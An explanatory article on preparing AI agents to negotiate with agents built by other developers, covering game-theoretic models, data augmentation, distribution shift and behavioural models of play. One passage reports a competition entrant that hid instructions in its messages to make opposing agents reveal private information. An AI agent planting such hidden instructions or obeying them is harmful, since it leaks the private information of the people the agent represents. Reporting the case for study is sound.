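# Combining game theory with data augmentation to prepare an AI for agents built by others

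## Why past data is not enough when other developers' agents are involved

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning that deals with systems whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Such systems include programs that buy supplies, trade shares, merge into traffic or play cards, and the other decision-makers are increasingly programs too. Developers usually prepare a system with past data, but these data are a weak guide to an unfamiliar agent, meaning one that another developer built and that was absent from the system's training. One proposed remedy combines game theory's models of strategic reasoning with data augmentation, which adds artificially produced examples, situations or training partners to the data.

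A retailer might hand its purchasing to an AI agent trained by self-play, in which one copy of the agent bought, another sold, and both improved together. Once deployed, the agent has to bargain with a supplier's agent from another company. Its training results were excellent, but they came from bargaining with copies of itself, and the supplier's agent may bargain quite differently.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how large the difference can be among agents that run on large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A buyer and a seller bargain over a contract $(q, T)$, in which the buyer takes $q$ units and pays $T$ in total. Each unit costs the seller 30 dollars to make, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two alternate offers for at most ten rounds, and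 if they reach no deal, both earn nothing. As the buyer, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 91 percent of the joint profit against a copy of itself but 61 percent against Google's Gemini-3-Pro. A developer who had tested Qwen only against its copy would therefore have overestimated its share against Gemini by 30 points. The same test would have underestimated Gemini's share as a buyer, which was 54 percent against its own copy and 79 percent against Qwen. Liang and Xu trained none of these models, so their figures concern testing against a copy, not training against one.

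Trials inside one company cannot show how its agents will deal with agents built by others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers, but every agent ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is drawing up negotiation norms for agents that will meet competitors' agents more and more often. It adds that one open question is how wary Anthropic's agents should be of the others.

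### The supply contract as a game

A simplified version of the contract, in which demand is certain to be 40 units, illustrates the basic ideas of game theory. The joint profit is then 1,200 dollars, and the payment determines how the two sides split it. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The buyer's agent can choose a hard policy, which claims 900 of the 1,200 dollars, or an even one, which claims 600. The seller's agent can choose a pliant policy, which accepts either claim, or a firm one, which refuses any claim that leaves it less than half.

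| Buyer's profit, seller's profit | Pliant seller | Firm seller |
|---|---|---|
| Hard buyer | 900, 300 | 0, 0 |
| Even buyer | 600, 600 | 600, 600 |

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other agent. The buyer's best response is to be hard with a pliant seller and even with a firm one. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. This game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. One pairs a hard buyer with a pliant seller. The other pairs an even buyer with a firm seller, who earns 600 and would earn no more by turning pliant. Self-play can settle on either. If the retailer's developer ends up with a hard buyer and the supplier's developer with a firm seller, each agent did well in its own training, but together they earn nothing. Cross-play, which tests agents from separate training runs together,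 can reveal such failures.

The contract is a mixed-interest game because both sides gain from a deal and from the right quantity but conflict over the payment. In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a round, one side's gain is the other's loss. The other agent counts as a partner where interests mostly agree and as an opponent where they conflict.

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, the average result that each side can guarantee itself with its best policy. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player secures it by choosing at random. The exploitability of a policy is how far its average result falls below the value against the worst opponent, so a player who always shows rock has an exploitability of one dollar a round. This measure is of little use for the supply contract, because the worst seller refuses every offer and all buying policies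 then earn zero.

If the retailer had a good opponent model, an estimate of the other agent's policy, it could calculate a best response. A good model is hard to get because it usually comes from observed play, and the next negotiation may involve different situations or behaviour from those recorded. Such a difference between training and deployment is called a distribution shift.

### The proposal of December 2020

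In December 2020 Jesse Clifton, who works on how AI systems with different goals might avoid conflict, asked in an online discussion how developers would train their systems to deal with those of other laboratories. He listed four possibilities. A laboratory could train against copies of its rivals' agents, perhaps with private information masked. Several laboratories could put their agents into a shared simulator. Each could train against copies of its own agent. Or each could engineer a distribution of counterpart policies with certain properties, which Clifton did not specify.

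A participant writing as Ofer doubted that developers would always have this choice. Systems that trade on financial markets or select content for social media may learn only from the real world, where other agents are just part of the environment.

Anthony DiGiovanni expected simulation to matter more than past data, for three reasons. First, accurate and current data about other laboratories' systems will hardly exist early on, because the systems are new. Second, if the systems keep improving fast, relevant data will stay sparse because older records will describe outdated versions. Third, even where data are abundant, developers have strategic reasons to keep their agents from being predictable enough for rivals to model from past behavior. He concluded that anyone deploying an AI among other developers' AIs will probably need some combination of game-theoretically informed models and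 data augmented to account for distribution shift.

When agents are new or change quickly, data on them is scarce, and collecting it faster would help. Faster collection does not solve the problem of deliberate unpredictability. A rock-paper-scissors player who randomises evenly could publish a complete record of past games without losing any advantage, because readers would learn only that each move comes up a third of the time, and every reply to that mixture earns the same on average. This problem matters most in zero-sum games. In a mixed-interest game, a seller often profits from being predictable, such as by having a reputation for refusing anything below half.

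Ofer maintained the objection, arguing that developers in stock trading and content selection have a financial incentive to train on the live system and can simulate it only to a limited extent. If that is right, it limits augmentation more than it limits strategic modelling, because a simulator that gets real traders' reactions wrong will produce misleading artificial examples.

Daniel Kokotajlo, now a prominent forecaster of AI progress, guessed that AI systems would come to learn continually on the job instead of being trained first and then deployed. Powerful systems would then, in a sense, learn from one another. He also doubted that laboratories would share copies of their agents, because they would guard the code closely. Clifton answered that overseers could still coordinate after deployment by fine-tuning their systems in simulations of rare, high-stakes encounters. Kokotajlo thought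 rivals would be too suspicious of each other to do this without a special effort.

Learning during deployment answers much of DiGiovanni's worry about newness and change. But it doesn't help with an encounter that happens only once, and when an agent keeps learning, its past behaviour soon becomes a poor guide to what it will do next.

Access to rivals' agents has turned out somewhat easier than Kokotajlo feared. Many companies keep their models' inner workings secret but sell access to the models, and Liang and Xu could have nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with one another. But a supplier adds private instructions to the model it uses, and these can matter a great deal. In the experiments with copies, the patience written into the instructions (how much a profit shrinks with each further round) accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the design could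 explain. Liang and Xu told both agents both sides' figures, but a real supplier would have no reason to disclose its own.

### The training objective and what deployment changes

Write $\pi$ for the policy of the developer's own agent and $\sigma$ for the policy of the other agent. Let $G$ stand for the game, which consists of the rules (what follows from each pair of actions) and the payoffs. Let $U_G(\pi, \sigma, s)$ be the return that the developer's agent can expect when play starts from situation $s$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

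$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho,\; \sigma \sim D}\big[\,U_G(\pi, \sigma, s)\,\big],$$

the expected return over a distribution $\rho$ of situations and a distribution $D$ of other agents. In pure self-play, $D$ contains only the current copy of $\pi$. With a training population, a set of artificial agents to train against, it contains many policies.

In the simplified contract, the buyer's best policy depends on $D$. If a share $p$ of sellers is pliant, the hard policy earns $900p$ on average and the even policy earns 600 regardless of $p$, so the hard policy earns more when $p$ is above two thirds. If nine in ten sellers in training are pliant, the developer will get a hard buyer that earns 810 on average. If only four in ten real sellers are pliant, the same buyer will average 360, while the even policy discarded in training would have earned 600.

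At deployment the agent's results follow a different expression:

$$J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho',\; \sigma \sim D'_{\pi}}\big[\,U_{G'}(\pi, \sigma, s)\,\big].$$

The situations ($\rho'$), the other agents ($D'$) and the rules or payoffs ($G'$) may each differ. The subscript in $D'_{\pi}$ indicates that the other agents may also be reacting to the policy $\pi$ that the developer has deployed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines a "train-test-deploy gap" as $J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$, and reserves the term for the part of the gap that such reactions cause.

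A learning algorithm built for a single agent does not separate these changes. From the buyer's side, the chance of passing from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ after its own action $a$ is

$$P_{\sigma}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \sigma(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where $b$ runs over the seller's possible actions. Put in a new seller and $P_{\sigma}$ changes, although the rules $P$ are the same as before. To the algorithm it looks as if the world had begun to work differently.

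Tests need to keep these changes separate. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single agent's interaction with its surroundings into five components, including the starting situation, the workings of the environment and the reward. It compares three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds, altering components separately. The algorithms' ranking depended on which component had changed, and none was best throughout. An agent that copes with unfamiliar situations may therefore still fail with unfamiliar partners. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, makes a similar distinction for groups of agents, separating changes of task, changes in the number and roles of the agents, and changes of partner. Reactions that a system itself provokes need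 their own category alongside these.

### Unfamiliar situations

Suppose the retailer has dealt with the same supplier's agent for a year and the agent's policy has not changed. Then a port closes, and the two must bargain in a shortage for the first time. Only $\rho$ has changed. Statisticians call the corresponding case in prediction covariate shift, which *Environment Shift Games* (Mey and Oliehoek, 2021) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same.

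A developer can use data augmentation to generate thousands of simulated shortages. But the simulator also has to produce the supplier's replies, and there is no record of how the supplier replies in a shortage. A game-theoretic model can predict those replies by using the supplier's costs and its other customers to work out which offers it would do best to accept. The prediction is usable as long as the supplier's agent roughly pursues profit. Augmentation alone would have to copy the supplier's replies from normal times, which are a poor guide to its replies in a shortage.

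### Unfamiliar policies

In this case, the situations and rules are familiar and only the other agent is new. *MetaMind* (2026) tests this in small team battles from the computer game StarCraft. The experimenters replaced one randomly chosen member of each trained team with a substitute from a population of agents trained beforehand. Only the teammate's behaviour and the conventions that went with it changed. With a little fine-tuning, the MetaMind method reached an average win rate of 62.7 percent over eight maps, while a competing method called MARIE reached 25.9 percent. The experimenters trained the substitutes themselves, so an agent from another company could well differ more from the original teammates than any of these substitutes did.

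Augmentation addresses this shift by widening $D$. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), agents train against specially made partners, called "manipulators", but face one another in the evaluation. That change of partner alone can make an agent perform worse. Its training data therefore also includes some play with the partners it will meet later, at a low weight so that the main training still dominates. "Data augmentation" is much broader here than in image recognition, where it means something like adding mirror-reversed photographs, because the addition is a whole partner with its own policy. The researchers had access to the later partners, but a developer who lacks its rivals' agents has to invent substitutes and hope that they are close enough.

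Strategic reasoning helps in inventing policies for other agents, because it rules out those that no profit-seeking company would want, such as selling below cost. This needs care, because agents can act against their company's interests. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest tier of models closed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite explicit instructions not to. In the simplified contract, the payoffs also don't determine whether the seller will be pliant or firm, because both types belong to an equilibrium.

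Some policies use moves that the modelled game does not include. Clubic describes an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one of the most effective entrants hid instructions in its messages that made the other agent reveal private information. A model whose only moves are offers and acceptances cannot represent this trick, and copies of an agent that bargain honestly with each other are unlikely to discover it.

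### Changed rules or payoffs

A strategic model should be most useful when the game itself changes, because one can put in the new payoffs and solve it again. Liang and Xu provide a test of this, since they varied how fast profits shrank with delay when they paired AI models from different companies. In equilibrium, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller gets 91 percent of the joint profit, and an impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets 13 percent. The buyers in the experiment got 81 and 46 percent. The theory predicted the right direction, but the change it predicted was more than twice the actual one because the AI models drifted towards an even split in both conditions.

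When Liang and Xu removed written messages and allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rose from 42 to 51 percent, while the results for Google's stronger models shifted in favour of the seller. The equilibrium benchmark gives no reason to expect either shift, because it is calculated from offers, payoffs and beliefs about demand and does not account for written messages.

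Augmentation deals with this shift by varying the rules and payoffs during training, such as discount rates, costs, and whether the agents can exchange messages. It covers only what the developer thought to vary. To learn the right lesson from bargaining without messages, the agent also needs simulated partners that respond to the lack of messages as real ones do. The OpenAI and Google models moved in opposite directions, which suggests that a single simulated partner would not be enough.

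### Behaviour that changes in response to one's own system

The developer causes the last shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought it into the theory of supervised learning, the learning of predictions from labelled examples, by studying predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model that uses the number of books in a household to predict a pupil's success. Families who hear of it can buy books. The distribution of the data becomes a function $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the model's parameters $\theta$. The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data, but the retrained model shifts the data again, and the model in use is always out of date. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a point they call performatively stable,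 where the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces.

A strategic model can in principle shorten the chase by working out the reaction in advance. The oldest version is strategic classification, in which people alter their details before a model judges them. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) sets out the standard formula, in which a person with true details $x$ presents

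$$x_{\text{br}} = \arg\max_{x'} \; u(x', \theta) - c(x', x),$$

where $u$ is the benefit of presenting $x'$ to the model and $c$ the cost of the alteration. Whoever has both functions can predict the shift before the model goes into use. For another company's agent, neither comes with any guarantee.

Predictions also depend on which game one solves. Suppose the retailer's hard buyer is earning 900 from pliant sellers. Within a single negotiation, a seller does best to keep accepting 300, so a best-response calculation for that negotiation predicts no reaction. But the supplier's developer can release a firm version of its agent and tolerate some failed negotiations until the retailer retrains its buyer to the even policy, after which the seller earns 600. Predicting this requires a game in which the two developers are the players and their software updates are the moves.

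Trivedi and colleagues call a policy self-undermining when a change that raises $J_{\text{train}}$ lowers $J_{\text{deploy}}$. They split the effect of such a change into a direct part, which is what the agent gains if the others stay as they are, and an indirect part, which comes from the others adapting. The indirect part is the sum, over the other agents, of how far each adapts multiplied by how its adaptation affects the agent's return. If the others adapt strongly and their adaptation hurts the agent, the indirect part outweighs the direct one. Trivedi and colleagues derive this result from assumptions rather than measuring it. The assumption that adaptation hurts fits opponents better than partners, because a partner that learns to work with the deployed agent makes the indirect part positive.

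The same authors doubt that better modelling can close the gap. They argue that large deployments create unprecedented strategic situations, that agents who expect a prediction will adapt to it, and that the joint behaviour of many different actors is too complex to compute. The lack of precedent is mainly a problem for learning from records, since a game-theoretic prediction starts from incentives and needs no earlier case, provided that the incentives are specified correctly. An equilibrium prediction can also hold when agents know about it, because by definition it gives no player a reason to deviate. The problem of choosing among several equilibria remains, as does the complexity, for which game theory has no general solution.

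Mey and Oliehoek are more hopeful. They propose including the change itself in the game as a variable. For example, traffic behaves differently at rush hour and at noon, but a model that includes the time of day can cover both with a single set of probabilities. For the part of a change that nobody can predict, they add an adversary with limited powers and plan for the worst it can do. They say this solves the problem "sometimes", because no one can anticipate a change that has no regularity. The proposal includes no experiments, and for the retailer the result would depend almost entirely on the limits placed on the adversary, since a seller with unlimited power to do harm would refuse every deal.

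Augmentation can capture this shift only if the added partners also learn while the agent trains. A fixed collection of sellers, however large, doesn't adapt to the buyer, so a buyer that trains on it can keep exploiting a seller that gives in easily, without consequence. If the sellers do learn, the developer has to decide how fast they adapt, what learning rule they use, and how many steps ahead they reason about the buyer, and each of these settings is a guess about what engineers at another company will do.

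## Predicting behaviour outside the data with models of strategic reasoning

Predicting how an unfamiliar agent will act in an unrecorded situation requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. Equilibrium theory assumes that every player reasons flawlessly, and in Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments it predicted a change more than twice as large as the actual one. Behavioural game theory, the study of how people play games, also starts from incentives but assumes that players reason only a few steps ahead and make mistakes.

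d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, define a behavioural model as a function that takes in a game and returns a probability for each of a player's actions. In symbols,

$$\hat{\sigma} = f_{\theta}(G),$$

where $G$ is again the game and $\theta$ is a handful of numbers that describe the player. Researchers fit $\theta$ to recorded play in old games. They can then put in the payoffs of a new game and get a prediction for it, even if nobody has ever played it. The method assumes that $\theta$ stays the same when the game changes.

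### Levels of reasoning

*Modeling Human Play in Games* (Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses a guessing game as an example. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The New York Times once invited its readers to play it against 61,140 others. If players may name any number, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero. The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. Once everyone has worked that out, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and the same reasoning repeats until only zero is left.

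Level-k models assume that players stop reasoning after a few steps. Level-0 players don't think about the others. If they pick at random, their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22.2. With a target fraction $r$, the guess at level $k$ is $50\,r^k$. If the organiser changes the fraction to one half, level 1 guesses 25 and level 2 guesses 12.5.

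Suppose in the records of the two-thirds game a fifth of the players are at level 0, half are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2. The average guess is then 33.3. With the same shares, the average in the one-half game falls to 26.3, and the best guess is 13.1. A predictor that only memorised the first game still predicts an average of 33.3, which leads to a guess of 16.7. The equilibrium prediction is zero in both games, so it also misses the change.

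In a cognitive hierarchy, players at level $k$ respond to a mixture of all lower levels. A level-2 player who knows the shares above expects two level-0 players for every five level-1 players. In the original game, this player therefore expects an average of 38.1 and guesses 25.4. The level-k model predicts a guess of 22.2 for the same player.

Both models depend on what level 0 does, because every higher level builds on it. Random choice is the simplest assumption, but d'Eon and colleagues list several rules of thumb that predict people better. A player may choose the action with the best possible outcome, or the one whose worst outcome is least bad. In the supply contract, a buyer following the first rule makes the hard claim of 900 dollars, while one following the second makes the even claim of 600.

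### Noisy responses

Quantal response deals with mistakes. Players choose better actions more often, but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual logit form, the probability of action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp[\lambda\, u(a, \sigma)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\lambda\, u(a', \sigma)]},$$

where $u(a,\sigma)$ is the payoff that the player expects from $a$ given its belief $\sigma$ about the other player. The precision parameter $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At $\lambda = 0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches a best response.

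The simplified supply contract illustrates how a fitted $\lambda$ produces a prediction. Being pliant gains the seller 300 dollars against a hard buyer and nothing against an even one. If the seller expects a hard buyer half the time, being pliant gains 150 dollars on average, so a best-responding seller would always be pliant. Suppose that 82 percent of sellers in the retailer's records were pliant. The natural logarithm of the odds, 82 to 18, is about 1.5, and dividing this by the average gain of 150 dollars gives a $\lambda$ of 0.01 per dollar.

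The retailer next wants to buy 10 units instead of 40, an order size that isn't in its records. All payoffs shrink to a quarter, so being pliant is now worth only 37.50 dollars more, and the formula predicts that 59 percent of sellers will be pliant. A hard buyer would earn 133 dollars on average and an even buyer 150. A retailer that relied on the old figure of 82 percent would expect 185 dollars from the hard policy and keep using it.

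This prediction depends on measuring payoffs in dollars. d'Eon and colleagues rescale the payoffs of every game to the same average and spread before fitting their models. This rescaling makes the two contracts the same game, so the model predicts 82 percent for both. The retailer can't tell from the theory which version is right, and would need records from contracts of at least two sizes to find out.

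Researchers often combine levels of reasoning with noisy responses. In a quantal cognitive hierarchy, each level responds noisily to the mixture of levels below it. The simplest version has two numbers to fit, one for the precision of responses and one for the distribution of levels. A quantal response equilibrium has no levels, and each player responds noisily to the other's actual noisy play.

### How well the models predict people

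Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player, and collected 93,460 decisions from people recruited online. Each participant played 20 different games, met a new opponent every time and received no feedback between games, so the data show how people approach a game they have not played before.

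Zhu and colleagues scored each model for completeness, a scale on which random choice scores 0 percent and a neural network given only the payoffs and the recorded choices scores 100 percent. A model halfway between them in accuracy scores 50 percent. The table lists these scores alongside the errors from the preprint, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024). An error is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual share of people choosing an action, averaged over games.

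| Model | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 22% |
| Level-1 quantal response with risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Level-2 version with a separate belief about the opponent's noise | 0.0182 | 86% |
| Same, with networks setting both noise levels game by game | 0.0109 | 96% |
| Same, with a network also setting the mix of levels | 0.0096 | 97% |
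| Neural network alone | 0.0073 | 100% |

The Nash equilibrium had a larger squared error than random choice, probably because an equilibrium often gives an action a probability of zero or one, while real people split their choices among several actions. Its 22 percent comes from a second measure, the share of variation explained. A model with one step of reasoning, some noise and some dislike of risk closes most of the gap, so for such simple games a developer gains far more by replacing perfect reasoners with fallible ones than by refining the fallible model further.

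To address the remaining gap, the first hybrid drops the assumption that $\theta$ is constant. A network takes the payoffs as input and sets both the player's own precision and the precision that the player expects of the opponent, while the quantal response formula still determines the choice. This raised completeness from 86 to 96 percent, so people's precision does vary from game to game. Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation to the complexity of the games. People respond less precisely when, for example, a game takes more steps of reasoning to solve or the payoffs are very unequal. An index built from such features correlated only weakly, at between 0.21 and 0.24, with how long people took to decide and how unsure they felt.

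A precision fitted to easy games will therefore be too high for hard ones. The network can still correct this for an unplayed game, because it needs only the payoffs, but it must have been trained on games of similar difficulty.

### Networks with strategic structure

The supply of games is usually much smaller, and an ordinary neural network then tends to memorise its training games. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, first tried to solve this problem with data augmentation. If people don't care about the order in which a game lists their actions, shuffling the rows and columns of the payoff table creates a new training example without collecting more data. Random shuffling greatly improved the network's predictions for new games. Zhu and colleagues used the same method, adding three rearranged copies of every game.

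But the network trained on shuffled games could still handle only games of the size it had trained on. Hartford and colleagues therefore built the assumption that order doesn't matter into the network itself, by applying the same weights to every row and every column. Their network, later known as GameNet, accepts payoff tables of any size, and reordering the rows or columns doesn't change its answer. Shuffling the data can teach a network the same assumption, but here the design did more because it also removed the limit on size. The design also excludes any real effects of order that may exist, which Hartford and colleagues left for later work.

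GameNet has two parts. The first predicts level-0 behaviour from the payoffs. The second is a series of layers, each of which calculates the expected payoff of every action against the other player's earlier layers and then applies quantal response. The output is a weighted mixture of these layers, where the weights represent the share of players at each level. Hartford and colleagues report that it predicted human play significantly better than the best earlier model, which relied on features designed by experts.

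d'Eon and colleagues asked which part was responsible. They proved that GameNet's first part, which was supposed to be free of strategic reasoning, could in fact predict an opponent's action and respond to it. Their replacement, ElementaryNet, cannot. Before doing anything else, it reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to one number, such as their sum or their difference. A strategic player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent and its own payoffs to respond, and one number can't carry both.

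The networks were tested on 366 games with 26,553 observations from 12 earlier studies. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted people's behaviour worse than a quantal cognitive hierarchy with two parameters. Adding one level of strategic response made it about as accurate as GameNet. Adding a second or third level made its predictions less accurate, perhaps because the extra flexibility let it fit noise in the training games. GameNet's first part alone did much better than ElementaryNet alone and roughly matched a simple strategic theory. This suggests that a flexible network can learn some strategic reasoning from data, but that fitting can't make up for a design that prevents such reasoning.

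d'Eon and colleagues chose their test games at random from the same 12 studies as the training games, and the results varied so much with the choice that they repeated the procedure 250 times. The experiment thus compares predictions for new games of familiar kinds.

### Pretraining on choices generated by a theory

A developer can also put a theory into the training data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this for choices between gambles, a setting with uncertain payoffs but no other player. They began with BEAST, a psychological model in which people compare expected values but also show tendencies such as fearing the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret. The method has three steps:

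1. Generate a large number of artificial choice problems and let BEAST predict how often people would choose each gamble.
2. Train a neural network on these predictions until it imitates BEAST.
3. Continue training, in very small steps, on the few real human choices available.

A prediction competition held in 2015 provided real data on only 90 problems, 30 of which were used for testing. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 artificial problems to pretrain a network. It reached a mean squared error of 0.0053, which corresponds to a typical miss of 7 percentage points. The error was 0.0099 (10 points) for BEAST itself, 0.0739 (27 points) for a similar network trained only on the raw competition data, and 0.0070 for the best earlier combination of theory and machine learning. On the larger 2018 competition, for which they generated about 85,000 problems, the pretrained network's error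 was 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for the winning entry.

A small test set can make a method look better than it is, so Bourgin and colleagues also collected 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 new problems. Pretraining greatly reduced the network's error when training data were scarce. With one percent of the training portion, about a hundred problems, the error was 0.016 with pretraining and 0.039 without it. With the whole training portion, the errors were almost identical, at 0.00945 and 0.00947.

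The retailer could copy this procedure, which is the most direct way to combine strategic modelling with data augmentation. It would generate many thousands of supply contracts, simulate the sellers' replies with a quantal cognitive hierarchy model, train a predictor on the results and then adjust it using the few hundred negotiations on record. However, real data can correct the theory only near the situations they cover. If all the recorded negotiations took place in normal times, the predictions about sellers in a shortage will come almost entirely from the theory, including any mistakes in it.

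### Whether theory transfers better

The case for strategic models depends on their doing better when the test data differ from the training data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this for human valuations of lotteries, not for games. It used data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Each participant stated the sure amount of money that seemed as good as a given lottery. The paper compared economic theories with two flexible machine-learning methods, first within each group and then by training on one group and predicting another.

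Within groups, the flexible methods were more accurate in 38 of 44 cases, but not by much. The error of prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of risky choice, was on average 1.06 times that of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Between groups, prospect theory did better. The random forest often transferred just as well, but its worst failures were much worse. Andrews and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error that any of their methods could reach when fitted to the new group itself. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

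In one of their examples, a group values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. A decision tree trained on this single case predicts 3 dollars for every lottery. Fitting expected-utility theory to the same case gives an estimate of how much the group dislikes risk. For a new lottery that pays 20 dollars with a probability of one tenth and 10 dollars otherwise, the theory predicts a little under 11 dollars, while the tree still predicts 3, although the lottery always pays at least 10.

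The advantage disappeared when the people changed but the lotteries stayed nearly the same. Participants in 30 of the groups, which came from different countries, had valued almost identical sets of lotteries. Among these groups, the transfer errors of theories and flexible methods were indistinguishable. The theory extrapolates to new lotteries, but it does not specify how a new population differs from the old one.

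This result supports using a strategic model when a familiar supplier faces a port closure or a new contract size, but it does not support expecting a model fitted to one company's agent to predict another company's agent in the same negotiation, which is the more distinctive problem with unfamiliar agents. The flexible methods also closed part of the gap when Andrews and colleagues trained them on three groups instead of one, so broader data can partly substitute for a theory.

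Zhu and colleagues trained their models on the main experiment and tested them on 500 new games with new participants. The plain neural network again had the lowest error, 0.0073, against 0.0081 for the fullest hybrid and 0.0160 for the level-2 theory with fixed parameters. The new games came from the same random generator as the old ones, so predicting them required little extrapolation from a network trained on more than two thousand games.

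In *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, Kolumbus and Noti (2019) predicted individual players' moves, step by step, in games absent from the training data. Standard networks beat established behavioural models in these games too. The networks needed information about the payoffs when they were given only a few earlier moves, but with a long enough history of play, that information no longer improved the predictions. Theory is therefore most useful to the retailer at the start of a relationship, when it knows what the supplier stands to gain but has seen little of the supplier's behaviour.

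The third finding favours combining the two. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) presents BEAST-GB, a hybrid of BEAST and machine learning. The hybrid predicted human choices in new experimental settings better than direct generalisation from the observed data. The paper argues that theory can be a useful anchor even where data are plentiful and the theory alone does poorly.

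### Strategic models of drivers

Strategic models are useful in road traffic because a self-driving car must predict drivers who are also reacting to it. A car waiting to merge can't assume that the gap in the next lane will stay open, because the driver behind the gap may close it after seeing the indicator. Larson's lecture slides, *Cooperative AI*, describe models that she developed with Sarkar and Czarnecki for this problem.

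Their models have three layers. In the non-strategic layer, drivers follow fixed rules and don't reason about anyone else. In the strategic layer, some drivers follow a version of quantal level-k reasoning adapted to situations that unfold over time, while others choose actions close to a Nash equilibrium as long as the outcome stays above a threshold. The threshold can apply to safety or to completing the manoeuvre, so the model can represent both cautious and pushy drivers. In the top layer, the planning layer, the self-driving car plans against a population that contains all of these types.

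Larson reports that the models matched recorded human driving well compared with alternatives from the literature. In simulations of critical situations, planning against the mixed population was effective and stayed stable when drivers' tolerance for risk changed. The slides give no figures for either result, but the planning layer is still a sensible response to the weakness that Andrews and colleagues found. If a theory can't predict which kind of driver is behind the gap, the car can at least avoid a plan that works with only one kind. When the car has time to watch the other driver, it can also choose among responses to different levels during the encounter.

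### Models of people applied to AI agents

All of these models describe people, and an AI agent need not resemble them. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans* covers research by Caroline Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Google, who compared how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The two groups approached the game in clearly different ways, and the article describes the similarities as superficial. Evidence from one simple game isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to use a $\theta$ estimated from human experiments unchanged for a language model.

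Liang and Xu's AI models reacted only weakly to differences in patience when bargaining. This could be explained by a low precision in the quantal response formula or by a level-0 rule that favours equal payoffs, one of those in d'Eon and colleagues' list. The two explanations lead to different predictions for larger contracts. If the agents are merely imprecise in comparing dollar payoffs, higher stakes should move them closer to the equilibrium, whereas agents that follow a rule of equal division should not change their behaviour. A developer who picks the wrong explanation will therefore fit the old negotiations but mispredict new ones with higher stakes.

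They also found that removing written messages changed how the agents split the profit. No model based only on rules about offers and payoffs could predict this change. The payoffs had not changed, so $f_{\theta}(G)$ would return the same prediction with or without messages. A strategic model of language-model agents would have to treat messages as moves or let $\theta$ depend on whether the agents can talk.

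There is also reason to expect that programs won't follow the human pattern of mistakes. Zhu and colleagues link the noise in people's choices to the difficulty of the calculation. A program that calculates expected payoffs exactly won't make more mistakes because a two-by-two game has lopsided payoffs. A program may also be very precise in the game it trained on and erratic just outside it, which a single $\lambda$ can't describe. Models of human play remain directly useful when people are among the players, including as an anchor for planning.

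For AI agents, it is more defensible to keep the model's form and refit its parameters for each agent. Collecting the data is cheaper than it was with people. Zhu and colleagues needed 4,673 participants, while a developer with paid access to a rival's language model can have it play thousands of small games. The developer could then repeat Andrews and colleagues' test by fitting $\theta$ on one family of games and predicting play in another. If the error stays low, the model's form works for that agent. The developer would need to repeat the process for a new version or a different set of private instructions.

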